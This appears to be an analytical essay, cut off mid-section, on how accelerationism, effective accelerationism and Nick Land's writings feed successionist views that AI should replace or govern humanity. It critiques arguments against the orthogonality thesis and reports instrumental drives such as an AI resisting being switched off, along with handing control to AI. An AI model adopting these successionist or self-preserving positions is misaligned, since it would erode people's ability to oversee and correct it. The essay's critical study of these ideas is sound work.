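# Accelerationist and techno-optimist ideology as a source of successionist attitudes

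## What successionism, accelerationism and techno-optimism mean

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or even good, for artificial intelligence to take humanity's place. Succession occurs when AI or other posthuman minds come to control the future instead of humans, or exist after humans are gone. A posthuman is any being or civilization that descends from humanity, by biology or by design, and is no longer human. Examples include someone who had copied their mind into a computer and then edited it past recognition, and an AI system that engineers had built from scratch.

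Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, proposed the term "successionism" in October 2024 "for lack of a better term". Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, defined it strictly: a successionist expects machines to cause human extinction within the lifetimes of people now alive, and accepts that outcome. Later writers use the word more loosely. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) applies it to people who regard AI as humanity's "rightful heir", think it wrong to restrain AI or bind it to human values, and would hand over the world even if that meant human extinction. Under this looser definition, a successionist need not expect extinction, only be willing to accept it.

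Accelerationists hold that the technological and economic process of modernity should speed up, or inevitably will. Techno-optimists hold that technology and markets are the main source of human good and that governments should restrain them as little as possible. Both terms are older than "successionism", and neither position is by definition about who should inherit the future. They connect to successionism because their proponents tend to describe technology and markets as a process with its own direction. A reader who accepts that description can start to find it natural, or even right, that the process should one day leave humans behind.

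### Who decides, and who exists

Humans could lose two different things in a succession, and a person can approve of losing one without the other.

Control successionism is the view that humans should no longer decide, and it comes in degrees. The mild form is a change in how societies govern themselves. Every institution so far has consisted of people, who can be corrupt and slow, and a state that could rely on provably honest AI officials might look very different from any existing one. Many people would accept that without feeling that humanity had surrendered anything. The extreme form holds that humans are the wrong beings to make choices and judgments about the world's future or their own lives, and that AI systems acting on their own will should do it for them.

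Experiential successionism is the view that a universe with only AIs, and no humans or animals left, could still contain everything that gives a universe moral worth, and could be better than a future with humans in it. This goes further than saying that AIs might have experiences that count morally. Someone can accept that AIs may suffer or flourish, and want the law to protect them, while hoping that they live alongside people.

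The clearest case of control successionism without the experiential kind is called "handoverism". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes it as a future in which humanity survives but entrusts its direction to AI. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Connor Williams, 2026) defines it as the belief that humanity should give some all-powerful AI ultimate control over the future of the species. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger writing as a guest of the research group Forethought, defends the idea, arguing that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. The blogger thinks this would go much better than freezing today's values, keeping humans in charge, or drifting into an unplanned mixture of human and machine power.

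That argument doesn't require anyone to die, but it does require a way to tell whether an AI's values have improved through reflection or merely changed. Humans would have to make that judgment before they gave up the power to reverse it. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish an AI's benevolence firmly enough. She also asks where the consent of most of humanity would come in, an objection that would hold even if the AI turned out to be as good as promised.

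The opposite combination is rarer but possible to imagine. The last human generation could write detailed instructions for the future, have no children, and leave obedient machines to carry out the instructions for a billion years. Human decisions would still govern the world after all humans were gone. Most of the successions that people hope for or fear involve both human extinction and the loss of human control, which is probably why the same word is so often used for both.

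The philosopher Émile Torres has a different complaint about the vocabulary. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) points out that many technologists who dislike the idea of separately built AIs displacing humanity still want to become posthuman, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres argues that if journalists write only about "AI successionism", readers will not notice that these technologists also look forward to the end of the biological species. Vox's reporter met both sorts at a single event: transhumanists, who hope to carry some version of humanity forward on different hardware, and posthumanists, who want descendants that have moved beyond humanity altogether. Torres is right that the two routes belong under one heading, and the broad definition of succession above covers both.

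Torres's next argument is more disputable. Some people want posthumans to exist but want ordinary humans to go on living beside them, which Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres thinks this is hopeless because unmodified humans would be useless to their successors while using up resources, so they would soon die out. That may be a good forecast, but it assumes that posthumans would care little for the people they came from, which believers in coexistence expect to avoid. Even if the forecast is correct, it does not show that those believers want extinction, since they may sincerely but mistakenly expect ordinary humans to survive.

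### Expecting it, not minding it, wanting it

The dam is an example of a more general confusion. People who say that AI will replace humanity may be predicting it, saying they do not much care whether it happens, or hoping for it, so only some of them are successionists.

Predicting succession does not imply approving of it. Critch, who named successionism, thinks succession is likely and works to prevent it. He puts the chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI at about 85%. Of this, 35 percentage points come from losing control of one of the first artificial general intelligences, systems able to do the full range of human intellectual work. The other 50 come from a slower process in which companies automate mining, construction, manufacturing and freight until machines can sustain an economy that neither employs people nor sells to them, and humans die out through pollution,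 exhausted resources or war. Critch asks readers to treat the figure as one they can help to change. He co-founded a healthcare company partly because industries that can serve only humans have a commercial reason to keep humans alive.

Teslo met an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome", he told her, though he thought it much better than everyone dying. By his own account he is not a successionist. Yet he was helping to build the technology, and he justified accepting this outcome by saying that nobody could now stop superintelligence. Believing that something is inevitable can have much the same effect as believing that it is good, because it removes any duty to resist. The two beliefs still call for different replies, since evidence that governments can slow AI development ought to influence the employee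 but would not persuade someone who wants machines to take over.

Indifference is harder to classify, because the word covers both people who have considered the matter and people who have not. After a New York symposium on building a "Worthy Successor" to humanity, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human writing and so in some sense the human spirit would live on. "I'm okay with it", he said. By contrast, the people Critch lists under egoism and shortsightedness would use powerful machines for their own ends without giving humanity's survival much weight. He likens them to tobacco companies and to oil executives who ignore global warming. Critch counts these attitudes among the sources of successionism because he wants to know what might drive an economy toward replacing people, and for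 that purpose it hardly matters whether an executive has a philosophy. It matters a good deal for tracing where successionist ideas come from, because an attitude explained entirely by greed does not come from ideology.

Other people actively want succession, for very different reasons. Critch says he has met people who would sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, and others who think of AIs as humanity's children and conclude that humanity should make way for them. He also mentions misanthropes who believe humanity deserves punishment for what it has done to other species, and he suspects that some people in love with an AI will come to find the idea of dying for it beautiful. Daniel Faggella, the market researcher who organized the New York symposium, compares consciousness to a flame that humanity happens to be carrying, and asks why humans should go on carrying it if AI could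 spread it much further. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a 2026 paper on what human control over AI consists of, cites Faggella as a successionist who explicitly opposes human torment and destruction, but notes that even his position allows digital species to replace humanity as we know it.

Everyday labels blur these differences. Qureshi, summarizing a podcast interview about the beliefs of AI researchers, repeats the term "successionist-lite" for those who feel "an indifference or even preference" toward a future that AIs run. These are very different attitudes. An indifferent researcher might support a safety policy that required very little sacrifice, while one who prefers AI rule would consider the policy a mistake however small the sacrifice.

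### From Warwick to Silicon Valley

The ideas that commentators most often hold responsible for successionism began in the philosophy department at the University of Warwick, where the British philosopher Nick Land taught in the 1990s. He and Sadie Plant led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that mixed philosophy with science fiction, computing and dance music. *Escape Velocities* (Williams, 2013) traces Land's central idea to the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. In the 1970s they wondered whether the revolutionary course might be to push the movement of the market further, to "accelerate the process", instead of withdrawing from it. They ended by advising caution, but Land did not, and he came to regard humanity itself as something that capitalism would eventually discard.

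Land's position had no settled name until 2010, when the critical theorist Benjamin Noys, who opposed the tendency, called it accelerationism. He was mainly describing the French theorists of the 1970s, who reasoned that if capitalism produces the forces that will dissolve it, radicals should intensify capitalism, on the principle of "the worse the better". According to Williams, Land carried that strategy further than anyone. The label began as a criticism, but some of the people it described later adopted it.

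Left-wing accelerationists, including Williams, want to use the technology capitalism has built to create a post-capitalist society, and they reject Land's faith that the market alone will bring radical change. White supremacists also use the word "accelerationism", but for a strategy of hastening social collapse through violence, which is unrelated to machines succeeding humanity.

After the 2016 American election, when public opinion turned against the technology industry, some of its workers looked for explanations in history and philosophy. *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, reports that one faction found them in Land and in the blogger Mencius Moldbug, who portrayed liberal democracy as a bureaucratic oligarchy. This is good evidence that people in Silicon Valley were reading Land. On this account, though, they took political ideas from him, and a reader can share his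 contempt for democracy without sharing his expectations about the human species.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began in May 2022, when a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced it in a post he later admitted was partly a joke. Forbes later identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into the dangers of AI. Members of e/acc want faster technological and economic growth, which Verdon justifies by appeal to thermodynamics.

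Whether e/acc is successionist depends on which of its founders' statements one reads. Verdon has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it does not matter to the movement whether minds are biological or run on silicon. Vox accordingly treats e/acc as a major amplifier of successionism. The New Atlantis, which is more sympathetic, reports that Verdon and his pseudonymous co-founder Bayeslord have repeatedly endorsed efforts to align AI with human welfare. Someone could sincerely hold both views, wanting AI systems to be reliable and good for people while thinking that nothing important would be lost if something else eventually replaced humanity.

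In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which named e/acc's thinkers among its "patron saints". Andreessen's hopes sound quite different from Land's. According to Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, he agrees with people who worry about AI safety that machines of human-level generality are possible, but he expects them to bring an age of abundance and is far more afraid that regulators will stifle the technology early on. It is unclear how he can promise benefits to humans and also honour a movement with no allegiance to biology.

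Critch's post followed a year later, so the word "successionism" came into use well after most of the writings that critics now blame for it. One would expect this order of events whether the writings produced the attitude or it developed independently among people who spend their days building and thinking about AI, and who adopted existing slogans along the way.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit offers an explanation that doesn't rely on Land or Verdon. He argues that AI progress and its dangers are painful to think about, so people will be drawn to any ideology that relieves the pain by presenting humanity's replacement as something other than a catastrophe. He says explicitly that he is asking why such ideologies spread, not whether they are true.

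Does learning where an attitude came from count against it? If an engineer believes that AI should inherit the world, many people will feel that the belief is discredited when they learn that he took it from an internet joke with roots in 1990s Warwick, or adopted it because the alternative frightened him. Yet a student can learn a sound theorem from a crank, and a belief adopted out of fear is sometimes true.

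## Nick Land on capitalism, intelligence and the end of the human

Nick Land left Warwick in the late 1990s and later moved to Shanghai, where he became a leading writer of neoreaction, a right-wing current that rejects democracy. His arguments about humanity's replacement come from two periods. In the 1990s he wrote about capitalism, in prose closer to cyberpunk fiction than academic philosophy. Two decades later he wrote about artificial intelligence on his blog Xenosystems. First Things' *A Primer on Neo-Reaction* dates most of the blog's posts to between 2013 and 2016.

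Land's writings on capitalism make succession look like the natural end of a process that nobody controls. His blog posts make it look good by treating intelligence as the highest standard, which leaves no grounds for regretting succession. The two arguments have different weaknesses, and a reader can accept one without the other.

### A thermostat and a runaway

In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land bases his account of capitalism on the distinction between negative and positive feedback, which comes from cybernetics, the study of systems that respond to their own output. Negative feedback keeps a system stable. For example, a thermostat set to 20°C might halve any departure from that temperature every ten minutes. If an oven heats the room to 24°C, the room will be 2 degrees too warm after ten minutes, 1 degree after twenty and half a degree after thirty.

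Positive feedback moves a system further from where it started. Suppose that €100 of extra trade leads merchants to buy €60 of new machinery, and that the goods from this machinery support another €120 of trade. If each round continues to bring 20% more trade than the last, the amount per round rises to about €620 after ten rounds and €3,800 after twenty. No merchant has to plan or even want this growth, as long as each wants a profit.

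Whether the process grows or dies away depends on the ratio of each round to the one before, which is 1.2 in this example. If the same machinery supported only €50 of further trade, the ratio would be 0.5, and the €100 would lead to €50, then €25, adding up to no more than €200 however long the process continued. That is still positive feedback, since each change causes another in the same direction, but it dies away. To show that modern history is a runaway process, one would therefore have to show that commerce and industry stimulate each other strongly enough to keep the ratio above one, and that nothing brings it back down.

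Land thinks that commerce and industry "mutually excite each other in a runaway process", which he identifies with modernity. He calls this process nihilistic because it has no aim outside itself: "It grows in order to grow." He describes humanity as its "temporary host, not its master".

The word "host" comes from biology, where a virus needs its host's cells to copy itself. Capitalism has so far depended on people to invent, work and buy. If machines could do all three, capitalism could keep growing without people. Critch fears much the same outcome, but Land treats it as where capitalism was always heading.

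Land's 1994 text *Meltdown* describes how capitalism stops needing humans. In Land's account, employers count human activity as a wage cost, so they buy machines to replace it. They also break work into ever more intricate sequences. The worker starts with pedals, levers and spoken commands, moves on to the synchronized, timed motions of the production line, and ends up in artificial surroundings that capture even the body's small adjustments. Owners are no more in charge than workers, because investors prosper only if they maximize profit. Eventually "markets learn to manufacture intelligence". At that point, anything still human about the economy is a sign that it has not finished developing: "Man is something for it to overcome: a problem, drag." Land calls everything that tries to hold the process back, from states to inherited identities, the "Human Security System".

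*The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, an article on the problem of capital in Land's philosophy, describes his conception of capital as itself an artificial intelligence, one alien to humanity. This goes further than predicting that capitalism will one day build such an intelligence. The magazine profile *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* quotes a line from 1993 in which he called capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an AI that assembles itself out of "enemy resources", meaning people. The time travel can be read as a figure of speech for a process whose every stage leads toward the same end, so that the end seems to pull the earlier stages along.

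Land named this idea "teleoplexy" in a 2014 essay for *#ACCELERATE#*, Mackay and Avanessian's anthology of texts from Marx's time to their own. The philosopher Reza Negarestani, one of Land's fiercest critics, explains the term in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025). Teleoplexy is a self-reinforcing process in which means become ends. For example, people first want money to buy things, then build firms whose purpose is to make more money. Land holds that such a process is "indistinguishable from intelligence" because it becomes steadily more capable, and that commercial signals such as prices guide its improvement. This links his two arguments, because if capital is a growing intelligence, then praise for intelligence is also praise for capital.

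### Dates and deadlines

*Meltdown* lists dates at which, Land writes, civilization passes through thresholds of compression: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. He gives no formula, but each gap is half the one before, falling from 256 years to one. If the series continued, the gaps would add up to 512 years, and infinitely many thresholds would have passed before the end of 2012.

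That is a much bolder claim than the one about mutual stimulation. Trade that grows by 20 per cent a round becomes enormous but never infinite, whereas a process whose steps each take half as long as the last reaches a limit on a definite date. Only the second kind of process could justify the sentence that follows Land's list, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Much of *Meltdown* is science fiction, and it would be unfair to judge it as an economist's forecast. Still, nothing of the kind happened in 2012, and if the dates are not meant literally, Land gives no other reason in the text to think that the end is near.

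By 2017 Land no longer gave dates and argued instead that the time for making decisions was running out. Deliberation takes time, he wrote, and an accelerating process leaves less of it for each decision, though people assume they will always have as much as they used to. Eventually institutions can no longer influence events. When people see the danger and announce that something must be done, accelerationists mock them for saying so only now.

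Land's argument is partly plausible, since a legislature that needs three years to pass a law will struggle with a technology that changes every few months. But he offers no measure of how long decisions take or how fast that time is shrinking, and governments have sometimes acted within days when a crisis frightened them. The argument is also partly self-fulfilling, because officials who accept that they are already too late will not try to act, and their inaction will seem to confirm it.

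### What Land takes from Deleuze and Guattari

Land found the philosophical version of the runaway in Deleuze and Guattari's *Anti-Oedipus* (1972). They argued that societies assign people, land and goods to fixed places and meanings, and that capitalism loosens those assignments, a process they called deterritorialization. For example, a peasant whose family has worked the same fields for centuries becomes a labourer who can sell his time anywhere, and the fields become property with a price. Land equates territorialization with negative feedback, the kind a thermostat uses, and deterritorialization with the escape from it. He calls deterritorialization "the only thing accelerationism has ever really talked about".

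Land also finds a precedent in Marx, who said in an 1848 speech that he favoured free trade because it broke up old nations, set workers against owners and so brought revolution closer. Marx expected capitalism to end when the workers took over, but Land leaves out that ending and gives the workers no role. He argues that capitalism is always destroying its own earlier forms, so destroying it and intensifying it are the same, and no outside revolution could transform it as thoroughly as it transforms itself.

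Deleuze and Guattari thought that capitalism rebuilds fixed territories as fast as it dissolves them, through states, police forces, families and nations, and that this rebuilding is part of how capitalism works. Land instead treats it as a restraint imposed on capitalism from outside.

The difference affects whether there is a runaway at all. If states and welfare systems are outside obstacles, the process could conceivably throw them off. But if markets need courts to enforce contracts, schools to train workers and central banks to stop panics, there is no reason to expect the ratio in the numerical example to stay above one once those institutions are gone. Land once came close to admitting this. Lyddon's *notes towards an accelerationist theology* quotes his early book on the French writer Georges Bataille, where he says that "there has never been 'capitalism' as an achieved system",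 because political intervention has always restrained competition. That restraint has continued uninterrupted for four or five centuries, which makes it at least as good a guide to the future as a tendency that has never operated alone.

### Where the account of capital contradicts itself

Land's 2017 essay defines capital as "nothing beside the abstract accelerative social factor". By this definition, anything that reliably speeds up society is capital. Land uses it to argue that left-wing accelerationists such as Williams cannot keep technological progress and get rid of capitalism, because whatever kept progress going would be capital under another name.

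If capital means whatever accelerates society, then "capital accelerates society" is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about companies, stock markets or private property. A state planning agency that doubled the pace of invention would count as capital too. Yet elsewhere Land writes about capital in the ordinary sense, with prices, wages and investors, and expects it in particular to escape political control. The claim that is true by definition does not support that prediction.

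Another difficulty is that Land confidently predicts that modernity is heading toward machine intelligence and away from people, though the direction of a runaway process should be hard to predict. Negative feedback makes outcomes predictable, as when a thermostat brings a room to 20°C whatever temperature it starts from. Positive feedback makes them less predictable because it magnifies small differences. Land knows this, since *Meltdown* mentions lock-in and increasing returns, the economists' terms for how an early accident can decide which technology wins, and he has written about the QWERTY keyboard as an example. He could reply that every path leads to machine intelligence because intelligence is useful on all of them, but that is a separate argument, which he develops on the blog.

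### Everything of value and where it came from

In the post "Hell-Baked", Land accepts the label of Social Darwinist, by which he means that Darwinian processes "have no limits relative to us". He argues that humans are products of evolution and have no position outside it. Eyes, intelligence and affection exist because countless creatures that lacked them, or had worse versions, died without offspring. He concludes that "everything of value has been built in Hell". He adds that creatures degenerate whenever the pressure on them eases, because harmful variations then survive along with the rest.

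If Land is right, protecting humans from competition with machines would interfere with the only process that has ever produced anything worth protecting. The historical part of his argument is sound for living things. Natural selection did produce eyes, for example, through a wasteful and brutal process.

The first problem is the word "only". Evolution produced minds that can design a watch, but it would never have produced a watch without them. Jessica Taylor, who once worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, makes this point in a long and largely sympathetic discussion of Land. She describes evolution as one learning method among several, and a slow one. An engineer can find out on paper that a bridge would collapse, without anyone dying. The way a thing came about also doesn't show what it needs in order to last, since a bowl fired in a kiln doesn't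 have to stay there.

Negarestani draws a sharper objection from the philosophy of biology, which distinguishes traits that are selected from traits that are selected *for*. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped animals survive. Similarly, the winners of economic competition may be intelligent, ruthless, well connected and lucky all at once. To show that markets select for intelligence, Land would have to show that intelligence made the difference, by considering what would have happened to a less intelligent firm in the same position, but he mostly just points to the winners.

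Taylor also notices that "Hell-Baked" conflicts with another of Land's posts, "IQ Shredders". There Land complains that cities attract able people and cause them to have few children. As a drastic remedy, he considers converting the human species into "auto-intelligenic robotized capital". Birth, death and inheritance would then no longer drive development. Machines might compete as traders do, by revising their strategies, without a generation having to die each time. Darwinian processes would therefore have a limit after all, set by capital. Land could answer that some kind of competition would continue, but he would then be relying on a different process from the one whose record he cites.

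### The orthogonality thesis and the drives that serve any goal

Much of the worry about advanced AI rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the thesis, pictured intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with possible minds scattered over the whole graph. A mind could be far more intelligent than any human and care only about the number of paperclips in the universe. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build.

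The computer scientist Steve Omohundro pointed out that some aims help with nearly every other aim. The paperclip maker will try to stay switched on, because it can make no paperclips once it is off. It will also seek raw materials, energy and better ways of thinking, because these help it make more. A machine designed to cure cancer would do the same. These aims are called instrumental drives, and people who accept the orthogonality thesis generally accept this idea too.

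Land does too, but he disagrees with the next step in a post called "Against Orthogonality". *Of Machines and Monkeys*, by the blogger Malcolm Pollack, reproduces the central passage, in which Land declares that the instrumental drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". Bostrom distinguishes final goals, which could be anything, from the drives that serve them. Land recognizes only the drives: survival, resources, efficiency and creativity. In his view, these are all that any mind really aims at, and paperclips, justice or the welfare of humanity are not real purposes in their own right.

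Land's evidence is historical: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." He means that final goals in nature have only ever arisen through the overgrowth of what began as a means to something else. On this view, parents love their children because ancestors who looked after their young left more descendants. He says that looking outside nature for a higher purpose is incompatible with scientific integrity.

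Even if Land's history of how goals arose is correct, it counts against his conclusion, because a means that has outgrown its original purpose has become an end. People like sweet food because sugar once helped their ancestors survive hungry seasons. Someone who puts artificial sweetener in her coffee wants the sweetness without the energy, so her goal no longer serves the survival it once helped secure. Similarly, parents will die for a child, and couples will adopt one who carries none of their genes. Natural processes produced these final goals, but Land's list omits them.

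The universality of the drives doesn't support Land's view either. That a paperclip maker and a cancer researcher both want electricity shows that it is useful for both of their goals, not that it is all they want. The argument for instrumental drives assumes the variety of goals that Land denies, since instrumental drives are means to other goals.

Pollack, who sympathizes with religious traditionalism without quite professing it, makes a different objection. He says Land may be right that no purpose exists beyond nature, but cannot know it. If Land is right, no goal is inherently better than another, and people are free to choose whichever they like. Land chooses intelligence and calls ordinary human concerns "monkey business", but his naturalism gives Pollack no reason to abandon his own choice, the health and happiness of human societies.

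Land's better argument is that minds devoted to improving themselves will defeat minds that are busy with other things. Two AI systems might each be able to grow by 20 per cent a year if they reinvest everything. If one uses a tenth of each year's gain to make paperclips, it grows by only 18 per cent a year, and after a century its rival is more than five times as large. This pressure is real, and it may well matter in a world with many competing AIs.

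But the paperclip maker can foresee this problem, put off making any paperclips until it is safe, and grow by the full 20 per cent in the meantime. Competition can therefore make very different minds behave alike for a long time without giving them the same goals. In Taylor's example, an AI that shared human values on reflection and an AI that wanted paperclips might both spend millions of years turning planets into computers and sending probes to other stars, and diverge only when they finally decided what to use it all for.

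Land's most interesting evidence is that humans invented contraception even though evolution shaped them to spread their genes. He infers that a superintelligence would examine the goal its makers had given it and outgrow it. Researchers who fear AI use the same example to show how hard it is to give a new mind the goals one intends. Their inference is stronger, because humans who stopped living for their genes took up music, religion, football and many other things rather than living for intelligence. The example shows that goals drift, but gives little support to the view that they drift toward a single goal.

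When readers object that a world governed only by the drives would have no room for people, Land treats the objection as human-centred fear. Such fear may explain why someone objects, but it does not show that the objection is wrong.

### Gandhi's pill

"Will-to-Think" is probably Land's best statement of the case for intelligence. It starts from a thought experiment that AI safety researchers use. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses, because he opposes killing now and can see that taking the pill would lead him to kill. The moral is that an intelligent agent will normally protect the goals it already has.

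Land changes the pill so that it makes Gandhi vastly more intelligent but may also change his values in ways he cannot foresee, because only someone who had taken it could follow the reasoning. Land thinks that whether Gandhi should take it depends on whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to acting rightly. He argues that Gandhi has to think in order to defend a refusal, and that if Gandhi trusts thinking enough for that, he has no good reason to stop there. Land also argues that those who refuse will lose to those who accept. He calls the choice "Boolean", meaning that it has exactly two options.

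Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for other ways to become more intelligent and choose the one least likely to disrupt his values. He could take half a pill, or wait to see what the pill did to someone else. He could also study ethics for ten years first, so that he had some idea which changes would correct his values and which would damage them.

Taylor defends Land against this kind of reply. She says that no such pill exists, that the example stands for thinking in general, and that ten years of studying ethics would itself change Gandhi's values. She thinks it obvious that values a person has thought about are better than values they haven't thought about, and she would take the pill herself. That seems right about many values, such as those concerning the treatment of animals. But not all thinking changes what people value. A student can learn most of mathematics and still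 want what she wanted before, and some philosophers study the foundations of ethics for decades and conclude that they may as well keep the values they have.

The pill example also combines a change of mind that comes from seeing a good argument with one that merely happens to Gandhi, as it might after a blow to the head. Gandhi has every reason to distinguish the two, but he cannot do so in advance because he cannot yet follow the reasoning. Trust in intelligence gives him a reason to welcome changes that come from good arguments, but not every change that accompanies greater intelligence. Land needs it to justify welcoming every such change if the example is to show that humanity should accept whatever a superintelligence turns out to want.

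The post ends with Pythia, Land's name for a superintelligence without human constraints, taken from the priestess of the oracle at Delphi. Land argues that people will need Pythia to get whatever they consistently want, so what they really want is Pythia. Negarestani replies that "dependency is not devotion." He needs oxygen to write, but it does not follow that he really wants oxygen and not writing. This reply defeats the argument as Land states it. Some people do love thinking for its own sake, and Land may be speaking for them, but their preference gives everyone else no reason to share it.

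### Between Land and Bostrom

Taylor agrees with neither side. The orthogonality thesis puts intelligence and goals at right angles, meaning they can vary independently, while Land's view puts them on a diagonal, where more intelligence always brings the same kind of goals. She thinks the true angle is somewhere in between, and calls this the obliqueness thesis.

She objects to Bostrom that having coherent goals requires intelligence. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. A trader could charge this person a penny for each swap and repeat the cycle until the money ran out. Economists call this a money pump. An agent that is safe from every such trap behaves as if it were maximizing a single consistent measure of value, but finding and removing all the inconsistencies takes an enormous amount of computation, more than simple minds can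 do. The kinds of goal a mind can have therefore depend on how intelligent it is, so the two axes are not independent.

The same holds for what goals are about. Taylor asks which arrangement of the stars into computers a rabbit would prefer. The question has no answer, because a rabbit has no thoughts about anything of the kind. Human values may provide nearly as little guidance on much of what a superintelligence could do. A good part of these values would still have to be worked out by thinking, though people who talk of giving an AI "human values" often assume that a finished list already exists.

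Against Land, she argues that even unlimited intelligence would not settle every question of value, because consistent minds can have very different goals. A mind that wants only paperclips can be immune to money pumps, and so can one that wants only symphonies. She sees no good reason to doubt that something close to the paperclip maker is possible in principle, though she is much less sure that anyone could build it.

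She is less definite about the form succession would take than either of the others. She suggests that humanity's influence on the far future might resemble that of the QWERTY keyboard, an accident of how technology developed that survives because later things grew up around it. She thinks this is more likely than a superintelligence with carefully preserved human values. This is a modest hope, but on Land's view there would be no reason for even that much to survive, whereas she thinks it depends partly on what people do now.

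### Winning and being right

Negarestani thinks of being human as a status that any being could in principle acquire by giving reasons, answering objections and correcting itself. On this view, a machine that could do this would be entitled to recognition, and keeping it as a tool would be wrong. His attack of December 2025 is therefore not a defence of the human species. He and Land agree that biology should not decide who inherits the future, but they disagree over what would entitle a successor to inherit it.

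As Negarestani reads him, Land holds that a self-improving intelligence will outcompete the others and that this success is all the justification it needs. Negarestani replies that winning is different from being justified. He makes the same complaint about prices. A low wage may mean that a worker produces little or that she has nowhere else to go, and the figure alone is not enough to tell which. Anyone who treats the market as infallible will mistake the effects of power for information about value. And if no one can say what improvement consists in, people can submit to it but have no grounds for calling it improvement.

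The Australian philosopher Vincent Lê defended Land in a 2019 article that Negarestani discusses. Lê argued that human reason-giving is itself parochial because it depends on human language and society, and that superior intelligences might sort true ideas from false ones better than any human discussion could. This argument has some merit, because past generations were confident of many standards that now look like prejudice. But people discovered those prejudices through argument and evidence. A contest for survival doesn't test whether ideas are true, because the side that loses may still be right.

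The essay is openly polemical, and parts of it are about Land's followers and his theatrical style more than his arguments. Its point that winning does not make machines right is no objection to Land if he merely predicts that they will replace people, a possibility the essay does not address.

### Whether Land recommends anything

In *The no-human future* (2026), an essay for Aeon, Lê argues that hostility to human narcissism, the habit of treating the universe as if it revolved around people, motivated Land throughout his changes of politics. Around 1988 Land thought a revolt against capitalism would be the best cure for this narcissism. By 1993 he had decided capitalism itself would be a better one, because a coming superintelligence would show how limited and accidental human intelligence was. Lê also set out this reading in his 2025 book *Unknown Lands*, which The Paris End (2026) calls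 the first book-length appraisal of Land. He wrote most of the book in 2017 and 2018, before magazines began to present Land as Silicon Valley's philosopher.

On this reading, Land offers humiliation and promises nothing to anyone. This sets him apart from effective accelerationists and from Marc Andreessen, who borrowed the phrase "techno-capital machine" to say that the machine works for us. It also explains how Land could move from the revolutionary left to the authoritarian right without feeling he had abandoned his subject.

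Calling something narcissism implies that people would be better off without it, so Land's use of the word does not show that he is only describing. People can also overcome narcissism without going extinct. They survived learning from Copernicus that the earth is not the centre of the universe and from Darwin that humans are animals.

In the 2017 essay Land writes as if reporting on a process that nobody can influence, but he also says that the point of analysing capitalism is "to do more of it". These positions are hard to reconcile. If people are only the host, advising them to accelerate the process is pointless. If the advice can make a difference, people have some control over the process and could use it to slow down. One way to reconcile the positions is to read Land as recommending an attitude rather than an action, as First Things does. In its account, other writers had described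 forces beyond human understanding that threaten to break in, and Land's contribution was the idea of welcoming them.

Land is less ambiguous in his blog posts, where he says that even a confused struggle toward greater intelligence is "immanently 'good'", and that people who want the economy to serve human ends are advocating the perpetuation of stupidity. These are value judgments, which a description of what capitalism does cannot establish by itself. The runaway argument, taken strictly, is only descriptive, so any recommendation has to come from his arguments about intelligence, which have more serious gaps.

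The profile of Land describes people in Silicon Valley who have come to think that an AI takeover is inevitable, and raises the question, on their behalf, of why they should not join it. Land's picture of capital makes the question seem natural but does not answer it. Jacques Camatte, a French Marxist of the 1970s whom Mackay and Avanessian include in their anthology, held that capital had already become independent of human will and had turned people into passive parts of its machinery. He concluded that they should reject everything capitalism had produced, and leave.

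## The physics that effective accelerationism appeals to

Land describes a process heading toward machine intelligence but names no law of nature that would keep it moving in that direction. Effective accelerationists think there is such a law in physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in Verdon's newsletter in July 2022, asserts that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted itself to capture more free energy and turn it into more entropy. Verdon treats evolution, intelligence and capitalism as cases of this principle, and thinks people should assist the process.

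According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon has a doctorate in quantum machine learning, worked on quantum computing at Google and founded Extropic, a company that designs physics-based computer hardware. He credits the principle to the physicist Jeremy England, who developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If Verdon is right, the laws of physics may lead to machines that use far more energy than humans, whatever people think of them.

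### Entropy, free energy and driven systems

Entropy measures how many arrangements of atoms would look the same to someone who cannot see the atoms. Gas spread through a room has more entropy than the same gas squeezed into one corner, because its molecules can be arranged in far more ways. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system practically never falls. When something releases heat, the entropy of its surroundings rises by the amount of heat divided by their temperature.

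Free energy is energy available to do work. A charged battery can run a motor. The air in a warm room contains much more energy than the battery, but it cannot run a motor unless its heat can flow into something colder. Free energy that ends up as heat in the surroundings has dissipated.

A driven system is one on which something outside keeps doing work, such as a liquid that someone keeps stirring. Without the stirring, the liquid would settle into thermal equilibrium, where the probability of each arrangement depends only on its energy and the temperature. Physicists have no such simple rule for driven systems. England hoped to find something close to one, which would help explain living things, since they all depend on free energy from outside.

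### A billiard ball that never starts again

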